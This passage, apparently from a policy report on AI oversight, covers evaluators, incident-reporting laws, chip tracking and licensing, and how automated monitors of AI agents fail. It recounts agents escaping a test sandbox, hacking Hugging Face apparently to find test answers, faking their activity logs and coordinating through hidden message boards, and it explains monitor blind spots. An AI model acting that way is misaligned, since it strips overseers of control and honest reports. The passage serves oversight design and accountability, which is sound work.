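The proposals exempt most small companies. Anthropic's would cover only developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on research and development. The objection is stronger for a company just above those thresholds. A rule that blocks releases when evidence is missing would probably hurt such a company more than OpenAI or Anthropic, because it would have fewer engineers to repair a broken test and might have to wait for one of the few available evaluators. Public or pooled funding for evaluators, which Anthropic also suggests, would reduce that disadvantage. Kimura thinks the rules could protect incumbents and still be necessary.

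### Acting before the evidence is clear

Companies have sometimes gone further than the law requires. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models, although it hadn't established that the model needed them. The company's policy at the time matched safeguards to levels of dangerous capability. The third level, ASL-3, was for models that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon.

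The tests of Opus 4 were inconclusive. In one trial, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those with Opus 4 scored 63%, according to the model's system card. Anthropic could not clearly rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, as it had for every earlier model. It applied the ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, without concluding that the model had crossed the threshold. These safeguards included tighter security for the model's weights, as well as filters that block help with biological weapons.

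Under an ordinary threshold rule, stronger safeguards begin only when a test shows danger, so a model with an inconclusive test keeps the weaker ones. Precautionary activation reverses this default, and the stronger safeguards apply unless the developer shows that the model is below the threshold. This allowed Anthropic to release the model immediately and keep studying what it could do, with the option of removing the stronger safeguards later if the model turned out to be less dangerous.

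OpenAI took the same approach two months later with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks online. The company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards meant for models that could.

Precaution still depends on the safeguards working. Anthropic had just activated filters for Opus 4 as a precaution after a test gave an uncertain result. The filters that were off on its contractor platforms from May 2025 appear to be the same ones.

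The approach was also practical because the ASL-3 safeguards already existed and blocked only a narrow range of requests. At higher levels, a developer may be unable to build the safeguards, so the precautionary choice would be not to release the model. Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026, partly for this reason. It explained that it had often been unsure after testing whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that a single company might be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards. The new version replaced most of the automatic stops with regular risk reports, in which Anthropic argues that the overall risk is acceptable, and with outside review of some of those reports.

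The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has two main capability levels. A model with "High" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development too. OpenAI acted on the "Critical" level in August 2026, when it paused some internal work on a model called Astra because the model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. But the framework lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

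Google DeepMind's framework, as revised in September 2025, sets an early-warning threshold below each dangerous level of capability, and the company prepares a response when a model reaches that threshold. The gap between the two levels gives some protection if a test is late, unless the next model jumps past both. For the most serious misuse risks, the company also reviews a written safety argument before release.

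None of these versions appears to set a fixed consequence for a crashed test or a missing log, so staff have to judge what the remaining evidence supports, usually with a release date approaching. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause near certain red lines, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

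### Evaluators inside the companies

When a company replaces fixed stopping points with an argument, it matters a lot who checks that argument. METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report covered the company's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing goals that nobody had intended. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and to the training meant to give the models good goals.

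METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic had shown METR examples that the public version left out, and these made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If a model is rated low risk because it is too weak to do much damage, that rating should not carry over to a more capable model, though evidence that safeguards work might. METR's conclusion therefore gives little support for releasing a much stronger model, even if nothing else at Anthropic changes.

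The review also illustrates the gap in Anthropic's proposed law. Anthropic published its report, and METR was a qualified evaluator and found no significant risk of catastrophe. Unless METR's access was too limited, the agency would have no violation to act on, even though METR found the evidence far from adequate. A fifth violation, for reports that an evaluator considers too weak to support their main conclusion, would close the gap. But it would also give evaluators much more power and give companies a stronger reason to pick lenient ones.

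In "An update on independent evaluators" (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced an arrangement in which six METR staff get access similar to an employee's and the company gives up its veto over METR's reviews, though it can still require narrow redactions. Anthropic compares the six to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Its other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

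OpenAI followed in mid-November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, according to OpenAI's "Our first phase of embedded assessments" (November 2026). OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The EU code offers a sensible limit on such delays. When outside evaluators test models already on the market, a company can delay publication by at most 30 business days, except in rare cases.

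An outside investigator's scope matters as much as its access. When the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face, they could examine only 18 days of activity. Mission Local reports that they also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. Bank examiners have legal authority, whereas an AI company could decline to renew an agreement with an investigator after a critical report.

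### Who had to report the Hugging Face break-in?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had turned off the filters that normally prevent cyberattacks and put the models on a network that was isolated except for one internal service that fetched software from outside. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached the internet, according to KQED. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find the answers to the test.

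About 1,200 agents, copies of the models working with little human direction, had found a message board where they could exchange methods, and about 700 joined the attack. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days and reached five customer datasets. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion before OpenAI had connected it to OpenAI's own tests. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

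The table shows when a report would have been due if OpenAI had learned of its models' involvement on the day the involvement became public. The company probably learned somewhat earlier.

| Law | Report goes to | Deadline | Due by | Did it apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | A state office | 72 hours | 24 July | No, not yet in force |
| EU AI Act and code | AI Office | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 26 July | Doubtful |
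| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | 5 August | No, according to the state |

An official at California's Office of Emergency Services told lawmakers that the attack "did not meet the threshold". Most of SB 53's categories require death, injury or catastrophic harm. Another covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". This category arguably applied, because the agents faked parts of their own activity logs and OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception. The state would still have had to find that the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

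Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in probably falls outside the EU's AI Act, because the Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market and its reporting duty applies to models already on the market. OpenAI attributed the break-in mainly to an internal research model it had never released.

Two facts complicate this reading. OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part, and the exemption may not cover that model's role if it was already on the EU market. The code, which OpenAI has signed in full, also commits companies to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which under the code includes development before release. But a voluntary code can't easily create a duty that the Act itself leaves out. Küsters wants the Commission to settle the question, and points out that aviation has independent investigators for accidents on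 test flights as well as commercial ones.

The Commission heard about the break-in anyway. Officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their incidents before going public (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). That was helpful, but the companies chose when to tell the Commission and what to include. In the United States, a group of state attorneys general had to write to OpenAI to demand information (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

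Even a clear duty might not have produced an early warning, because these deadlines start when the company finds out. OpenAI's monitoring missed the agents' coordination. OpenAI discovered it about two months later, when unusually heavy traffic from the models caused an outage, according to Küsters. OpenAI then reset the message board and fixed the flaws behind it, but a model still running rebuilt the board within two days, and the attack on Hugging Face followed. A 15-day deadline counted from the first irregular activity in May would have expired before the attack.

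In a separate case that raises the same problem, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki for two months and made about 18,000 posts to pass messages. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. The company has since filed an incident report with the Commission, which won't say when it received the report, according to TNW. The date matters because the AI Act requires such reports "without undue delay". It is also unclear which of the code's deadlines applied, because nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or caused measurable harm.

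On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not under SB 53. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If that is right, voluntary disclosure covered about a third of the cases, and the state learned of the rest months after the break-in, once it had opened an investigation and served a subpoena.

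OpenAI now wants California's SB 53 to require monitoring for serious incidents while companies train and test their models. That would address part of the problem, but the definition of an incident also needs to cover any escape from a test environment into someone else's systems, whether or not anyone was hurt. Anthropic's proposed federal law doesn't do this. Its definition closely follows California's, including the exception for evaluations, so it probably wouldn't have required a report on the Hugging Face incident either.

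## Compute records and chips that must keep reporting

Much compute telemetry comes from companies other than the developer, such as those that make AI chips or rent them out, while most evaluation results and incident reports come from the developer itself. A regulator could therefore use the telemetry to check what a developer reports, or to find a developer that has reported nothing.

### Who holds the records

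Cloud companies hold some of the most useful records because they need them for billing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists records of the types of chip a customer uses, the hours it uses them, how they are networked and how much power they draw. Software using similar data has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it on customers who disguise their work. Each cloud company also sees only its own customers, and a developer can split its work among several companies or use its own chips.

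Electricity meters cover private data centres too, but power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Some chips, such as Nvidia's H100, count their own operations, but engineers designed those counters for debugging, so they are weak evidence when an owner wants to cheat. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the UK all relied on developers' own figures for training compute and had no independent technical way to check them.

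Chip makers know whom they sold to, but buyers resell chips and smugglers divert them. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Nvidia's tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, monitors just over 100,000 chips (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that runs export controls, knows which shipments it has licensed, but a licence doesn't show where the chips are a year later.

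### Checking where a chip is

A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a message quickly. A server at a known location sends the message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives within four milliseconds, the signal covered at most 800 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 400 kilometres of the server. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but can't make it seem closer.

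*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the US think tank IAPS, finds that software for verifying chips' locations is feasible and relatively cheap, and suggests combining it with a central chip registry. The method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country a chip is in, but not to detect a move to a nearby warehouse.

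*Tracking AI Chips*, by CSET, a research group at Georgetown University, recommends combining these checks with physical inspections to follow up leads. It proposes making one organisation responsible for knowing where every chip should be, even after a resale, and having a certified third party run the servers. CSET expects the system to help catch smugglers but thinks the method's shortcomings have had too little attention.

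Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a way to verify whether exported chips have been diverted. The department could choose location checks, but the bill would also allow "periodic" audits instead. Rehman objects that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, because a smuggler who knows the date can prepare.

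Even the bill's toughest option would have a chip signal its location when it comes online, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). If the chip then ran for months without another signal, the regulator would know only where it was when it came online. Requiring the chip to signal at fixed intervals would avoid this.

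The chip industry's trade association called the requirements "potentially infeasible", but Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could meet them. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach the bill and two other chip export bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but this one isn't law yet.

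Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. It gave no start date. It will also keep checking in person that chips are still at customers' sites.

A chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it, since a company in China can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers this case. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 760 H100s at about 15,800 units each.

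Data centres that share their work count as one. Those that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. To enforce the rule, BIS needs to know each customer's parent company, and the cloud company is most likely to have that record. If that record is lost, even perfect location data won't reveal a violation.

### A chip that needs a renewed licence

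A location check can show that a chip has gone missing, but someone still has to find it. Under several proposals, the chip would stop working by itself unless it kept receiving licences. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a version that uses firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip:

1. The regulator creates a small file with the chip's identity, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work. It signs the file cryptographically so that the chip can detect a forgery.
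2. The chip checks the signature, the identity and whether it has used this licence before. If everything is in order, it records the number and adds the allowance to a meter.
3. The meter counts down while the chip runs.
4. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. Without one, it won't compute anything.

The example licence in the paper allows 10¹⁵ cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use them up in about a week.

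The chip stops running unless it receives a renewal, so the regulator never has to send a stop signal. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that an owner could block such a signal, because the owner controls what reaches the chip. Blocking a renewal, however, only makes the chip stop sooner.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also considers letting the chip run at reduced capacity until a new licence arrives, rather than stopping it completely, which would make it fail-degraded. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests always allowing a basic set of safe actions. A hospital might then be able to keep using a model it already had while large training runs stayed blocked. But the chip would have to tell the two kinds of work apart, which is much harder than counting clock cycles.

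Firmware is also vulnerable to physical attacks. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes building thousands of small security circuits into each chip, with separate authorisation for every circuit. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the chip. Each circuit generates a random number and accepts only a licence issued for that number, so nobody can reuse a licence.

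Petrie estimated in 2024 that the firmware version could be ready within a year. Designs that need new hardware will take longer. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure metering on chips, and another four years before enough chips have it. The committee's version of the Chip Security Act requires a way to detect diverted chips, which is a much smaller step than making them stop working.

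### When one side goes dark

If the network fails, chips keep running until their allowance is used up. Petrie's 2025 paper recommends licences that last for days, to give people time to set up a satellite link or deliver new licences on a storage device. A longer licence makes an outage less disruptive but also lets a stolen chip run longer.

Losing power as well as the network is much worse, because in the 2025 design the allowance resets to zero when a chip loses power, and the restarted circuits need licences for new random numbers. A storm that cut both could leave the chips unusable after power returned, even if their licences had been valid for another week. The 2024 design solves this problem by letting a chip store spare licences, but an owner could then stockpile them to outlast a ban. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing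 more.

The licensing body can also shut down. Suppose licences last 30 days and a million chips renew evenly over the month. If the body closes, about 33,000 chips stop each day, and none are running after 30 days. A closure as long as the 43-day US government shutdown of 2025 would leave every chip idle for the last 13 days. Automatic renewal for owners with complete records would prevent this, provided the computers that sign the licences kept working without staff.

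An attacker who destroyed every copy of the signing key would permanently disable the chips, and one who stole it could license any chip. Regulators can keep backups and divide the authority to sign among several bodies, but they must then decide how many signatures a chip needs. Suppose three bodies hold one key each. Each body is unavailable 1% of the time and has a 1% chance of having its key stolen, and these events are independent.

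| Signatures needed | Chance that chips can't renew | Chance that a thief can license chips |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 0.0001% | 3% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three | 3% | 0.0001% |

The same choice determines who can abuse the switch. If a chip needs all three signatures, any one body can turn it off. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* mentions accepting a licence from any one of several governments. A hostile government then couldn't disable another country's chips by itself, but one lenient government could license anything. Requiring two of the three signatures seems the best compromise, unless two of the governments are close allies.

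If an owner stops reporting, the system is usually meant to stop its chips. A stolen chip soon becomes useless because the thief can't apply for renewal. But the owner could also be a bankrupt cloud company whose servers hospitals still rely on, so the rules should let someone else apply on its behalf.

Whoever controls licence renewal probably poses the greatest danger of abuse. A government could stop a company's chips over a political dispute, or threaten another country's whole AI industry during trade talks. When the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict two models in June 2026, the company had to carry out the order. With chip licences, the government could wait for them to expire. Petrie would keep chip makers out of renewal decisions because of their commercial interests, but leaves open who should decide. One protection would be to require a published reason and a quick appeal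 for every refusal, and to keep the chips running at reduced capacity during the appeal.

### How many missed heartbeats are too many?

An overseer that tracks chips by heartbeat has to decide how many missed heartbeats to tolerate. Suppose a million chips are each due to send one heartbeat a day and miss 2% of them for innocent reasons, such as maintenance. If the misses are independent, the chance that a chip misses two particular days in a row is 0.02², or 0.0004. Acting after two misses in a row would therefore produce about 400 false alarms a day.

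| Misses in a row before acting | False alarms a day | Real disappearance triggers action after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 1 day |
| 2 | 400 | 2 days |
| 3 | 8 | 3 days |
| 4 | 0.16 | 4 days |

Suppose smugglers also take 20 chips a day. If investigators act after two missed reports, they get about 420 alarms a day, of which 5% are real. If they wait for a third missed report, they get about 28, of which 71% are real. The extra day's delay seems acceptable, since a few chips can't train a frontier model in a day. The overseer could still send the owner an automatic query after two missed reports, and reserve inspections and penalties for chips that still don't report.

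A chip's missed heartbeats are rarely independent, because a cable that broke yesterday may still be broken today. If a chip that misses one heartbeat has a 50% chance of missing the next, acting after two misses in a row produces 10,000 false alarms a day, and acting after three produces 5,000. An overseer should measure how long ordinary faults last before choosing a threshold.

A regional outage violates the assumption even more. Suppose a network failure cuts off 50,000 chips for three days. On the third day, all 50,000 trigger an alarm instead of the expected eight. A team that can investigate 100 chips a day would need 500 days to check them all. If chips halted automatically after three misses, every company in the region would lose its computing power at once.

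The overseer can group silent chips by network and treat a large group as one fault. But an owner who planned to move 5,000 chips could then unplug them all at once and blame the network, so the network operator should have to confirm the outage. Smugglers could also take chips during a real outage, so the overseer should start counting missed heartbeats again once the network is back. At the original 2% rate, fewer than one of the 50,000 chips on average would miss the next three heartbeats by chance, so inspectors could visit any that did.

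When a chip resumes reporting after an outage, its heartbeat signal shows roughly where it is now, but not where it was or what it did during the outage. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem on a much larger scale in Iran.

### The missing record in Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks countries' inventories of nuclear material. After inspectors measure uranium, they can seal the containers and leave cameras running. If the seals are intact at the next visit and the recordings show nothing unusual, the earlier measurement still holds. Inspectors call this continuity of knowledge. If a camera is off for a month, they can't rule out that someone moved material while it was off, even if everything looks the same afterwards.

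IAEA inspectors in Iran lost this continuity in stages. In February 2021 Iran stopped giving them recordings from some of the agency's cameras, and in June 2022 it removed cameras, including some at workshops that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors still visited the enrichment plants and measured the uranium there, but they no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran had built.

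In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed the enrichment plants. Iran hasn't let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites since, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The IAEA last estimated that, as of 13 June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, which is close to weapons grade.

If inspectors returned tomorrow and found 390 of the 440.9 kilograms of uranium, the other 51 might be under rubble, or Iran might have hidden them or enriched them further. By the IAEA's measure, about 42 kilograms would be enough for one bomb after further enrichment. Even finding all 440.9 kilograms wouldn't rule out other enriched uranium, because Iran could have produced more elsewhere with centrifuges that nobody had counted. Inspectors can measure what is there now and start a new record, but they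 can't reconstruct everything that happened while no cameras were recording. The IAEA has said that it can't restore continuity of knowledge for the centrifuges.

By December 2026 the gap at the bombed sites had lasted nearly 18 months. The IAEA said in a report on 13 November that it was "increasingly concerned" about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran had declared in 2025 but never let it inspect. The agency doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). In the most recent quarter, inspectors entered only the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026).

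New strikes on nuclear sites in a second war, which began on 28 February 2026, have also made the recount harder. The IAEA now suggests "incremental steps" towards access, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

Iran's state broadcaster Press TV reports in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) that Iran's ambassador to the IAEA argues that blaming Iran for the lost monitoring reverses cause and effect. The attacks did start this part of the blackout. But inspectors know less every month, whoever is at fault, and the return of UN sanctions in 2025 didn't restore their access.

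The United States and Russia lost less information when they stopped exchanging data under New START, the treaty that limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 and stopped sending data, and the United States then withheld its own. The treaty expired in February 2026. Each side could still use its own satellites to count the other's missile silos, submarines and bombers. But satellites can't show how many warheads a missile carries, which inspectors used to check, so both sides' estimates became less certain. Neither government could turn off the other's satellites, whereas the IAEA needs Iran's permission to enter a plant.

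### Recounting the chips

Satellites would be less useful for a chip registry. Ansari notes that infrared images can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat, but they don't show the serial numbers of the chips inside. After a long gap in tracking, someone has to count the chips on site.

Counting the chips after a gap in tracking takes more work the longer the gap lasts. Suppose a registry covers a million chips, and each day 0.1% of them move, break or change hands. After a week without tracking, about 7,000 records may be wrong. After 90 days the figure is about 86,000, and after a year about 306,000. Once heartbeat signals resume, they might confirm the chips that haven't moved, but investigators would have to trace the rest. If they can trace 500 a day, they need two weeks after a one-week gap, nearly six months after 90 days and about 20 months after a year. The real increase in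 work is probably steeper, because over a longer gap more chips change hands twice and more of their owners go out of business.

A recount also can't show what the chips did. Uranium in a sealed container isn't being used, but chips that never moved may have trained a model. Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second. In 29 days they can perform 10²⁵ operations, the amount of training compute above which the EU's AI Act presumes a model has high-impact capabilities. In 90 days they can perform three times as many, and an inspector who recounted them would still find none missing.

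For a cluster of that size, an overseer should therefore keep any gap well below 29 days. If a gap lasts longer, the overseer needs another record of what the chips were doing, such as a utility's power readings. Readings close to idle could rule out that the chips were training a model, though power readings can't prove that they were.

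## Automated monitors that lose their inputs

Power readings can show that a model was running, but not what it did. Developers use automated monitors to check the work of AI agents. These agents use tools such as a web browser or a code editor and may take thousands of steps in a day. If an agent's monitor loses its inputs, people don't have time to decide on a response before the next step, so the developer has to program the response in advance.

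### What a monitor reads

A monitor can read three main kinds of input. The first is the agent's actions, such as running a command or submitting a form. The second is written reasoning, also called chain of thought, which is the text a model produces while working out what to do. The third is the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes as it runs, which small programs called probes can search for signs of trouble.

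These inputs are poor substitutes for one another. In *Loss of Oversight*, a report for the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) rate written reasoning as the most informative input at present. Actions alone provide a minimum level of oversight, which works when a harmful action looks obviously harmful. If an agent deletes a folder of test results, its reasoning might show whether it was freeing disk space or had confused two folders, but the action alone wouldn't. Developers have started to use simple probes of models' internal activity in some products, but more advanced ways of reading that activity aren't ready for broad safety-critical use.

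A monitor's timing matters as much as its input. Some monitors read a proposed action and approve or block it before it takes effect. Others read the transcript afterwards, which costs less and doesn't slow the agent down.

### Fail-open and fail-closed

A monitor that checks actions in advance sometimes can't check one, because its input is missing or it has crashed. If the monitor is fail-open, the action goes ahead anyway, and if it is fail-closed, the system blocks the action. Programmers can make this choice without noticing when they set how long an agent waits for the monitor's answer. If an agent carries on after two seconds without an answer, its monitor is fail-open, and heavy traffic alone could delay the monitor enough to let unchecked actions through.

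A monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards is in effect always fail-open. It can't block actions the agent has already taken, and if the transcripts never arrive, the agent keeps working as usual. A developer can partly fix this by making new work depend on earlier reviews. For example, agents might start new tasks only if the monitor has read every transcript more than six hours old. If transcripts stopped arriving, new tasks would then stop within six hours, though this wouldn't undo what the agents had already done.

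According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), before the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests came to light in July, the company monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the evaluations ended. In August it added a classifier, a program that sorts actions into acceptable and suspicious. When the classifier detects an attempt to escape a test environment or unexpected internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

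Software can also be fail-open because of how it does its sums. Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose allowing an action only when:

S ≥ B + ε

S is an estimate, based on the available evidence, of the agent's capacity to act correctly. B is a cautious estimate of the risk that the monitor can't observe directly, and ε is a safety margin. The three parts of B cover changes in the agent's behaviour, unfair treatment of some groups, and series of actions that are harmful together although each one looks fine. For example, an agent might pay the same $4,800 invoice five times, with each payment looking normal on its own.

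Let S be 0.6, ε be 0.1 and the three parts of B be 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. The action needs a score of 0.7, but S is only 0.6, so the system blocks it. Suppose the monitor then loses its history of past actions and can't calculate the third part. If the software treats the missing part as zero, the action needs only 0.3 and goes ahead. The lost data makes the agent look safer, although it is no safer than before. Conservative substitution would avoid this mistake. Marín and Chaudhary warn that a system without continuous monitoring implicitly makes it.

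In the paper's design, each check can only tighten the decisions of earlier checks, and a complete stop is always available as a last resort. The design has not yet been tested on real agents, and the paper leaves partial failure of the checks to future work, so it doesn't settle what to do when monitoring data is lost.

Blocking all of a robot's actions when its monitor fails can also be dangerous. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) put a separate software layer between an AI agent and the robot it controls. The layer is fail-closed by default, but they admit that this can itself cause failures. A robot that freezes when its monitor crashes might be blocking a fire exit or holding a heavy load over someone's head.

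The simulations also suggest that checking an action beforehand is much easier than catching a problem halfway through. Over 1,000 randomised trials, the layer blocked 96.2% of unauthorised actions but missed 38.7% of the violations that arose while the robot was already moving. The monitor was running in these trials, and a fail-closed rule wouldn't have helped with the missed violations because the software detected nothing wrong.

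### How much monitors read, and how late

The blog ai.rud.is (2026) collects some of the coverage figures from Anthropic's August risk report. The figures are for monitors that review the company's internal use of its models after the fact.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended reasoning, from common agent software | The output | 100% |
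| Output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | The output | 5% |
| Tool calls with significant effects, from common coding agents | The request and the output | 25% |

Sampling works reasonably well for finding habits but is likely to miss single events. Even if the monitor recognises every harmful action it reads, a 5% sample has only a 5% chance of including an action that happens once. The agent would have to repeat the action 45 times for the chance of catching it at least once to reach about 90%, or eight times with a 25% sample. A developer that wants to catch one irreversible mistake therefore needs to review every action of that kind, preferably before it is carried out. Anthropic has since extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

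Coverage figures don't show delay, since a monitor could eventually read 100% of transcripts and still catch a problem months late. Past incidents give some idea of the delay, though they are the cases where something went wrong. Anthropic took about seven months, from January to August, to find its break-in, and OpenAI took about two months to discover that its agents were coordinating.

### A graded response to a lost input

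Developers have options between carrying on and stopping everything. *CAGE-1* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI agents in businesses, lists several for when evidence is incomplete. The system can block the action, pass it to a person, quarantine it, narrow it, or mark the output as having no effect.

Imagine a coding agent whose monitor stops receiving its written reasoning at 2 a.m. but still sees its actions. A graded response could have five parts, all starting at once:

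1. Hold irreversible actions. The agent can draft an email or prepare a payment, but the system won't send either.
2. Allow reversible actions within limits. The agent can edit a copy of the code, with every version saved, for up to two hours or 200 edits.
3. Narrow its permissions. The system withdraws internet access and the passwords to live systems, which the agent doesn't need for those edits.
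4. Alert a person. The message gives the lost input, the time it stopped and the actions on hold.
5. Record the gap. The log lists what the agent did during it, so that staff can review those actions later and nobody counts the period as free of incidents.

The response should depend on which input is missing. If the monitor loses the agent's reasoning, it can still judge the edits directly. If it loses the record of actions, the reasoning is a weak replacement, because an agent's account of its work can differ from what it did. Holding all actions would then make more sense.

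Telling reversible actions from irreversible ones is harder than it looks. Staff can delete an unwanted copy of a file, but not after the agent has sent it to another company. They need to classify actions before a blackout and treat doubtful ones as irreversible. The limits must also apply to all agents combined, since 1,000 agents allowed 200 edits each could make 200,000 changes in two hours.

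*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends platform-wide caps on the number of agents running at once and the resources they use. It also recommends a time limit after which an agent shuts itself down if the program directing it has disappeared. Like an expiring chip licence, the time limit works without anyone sending a stop signal.

### False stops and backlogs

Stopping an agent for no reason wastes its work, may leave a job half done, and takes up the time of whoever checks the alarm. For example, a company's agents might take a million actions a day, ten of them harmful. If its monitor catches nine of the ten but also flags 0.5% of the harmless actions, it raises about 5,000 false alarms a day, and fewer than one alarm in 500 is real. At three minutes per alarm, checking them all takes 250 hours a day, or about 31 full-time reviewers.

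People who see hundreds of false alarms for every real one will probably start dismissing alarms without checking them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* attributes both fatigue and too much trust in automation to the volume of agents' activity. Anthropic had a similar problem with its monitors for training environments, the practice tasks from which its models learn. By spring 2026, its automated review was flagging faulty environments faster than staff could deal with them. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, and those environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

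The company froze changes to these environments for about a month from April and rebuilt its review process. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and returned them to use only after repairs. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. This should reduce careless dismissals, but it also gives reviewers more work if the number of flags stays the same.

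A graded response reduces the load, because only some alarms need an immediate answer. If 2% of the company's actions are irreversible and false alarms are spread evenly, about 100 false alarms a day concern irreversible actions, and these take five hours in total to check. The other alarms can wait while the agent does other work.

A blackout is much worse, because the system holds every irreversible action, about 830 an hour, while the monitor is down. If a person can check 20 an hour, the company would need 42 reviewers on duty at all times. With fewer, it would soon have a backlog like the one that stranded Waymo's cars in San Francisco. Most held actions should wait until the monitor is back, and people should review only the urgent ones.

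The backlog also lasts longer than the fault. If the monitor is down for six hours and has 20% spare capacity when it comes back, it needs another 30 hours to read what it missed. The limits on the agents should stay in place until the monitor has caught up, at least for agents that did anything unusual during the gap.

### When the monitor seems fine

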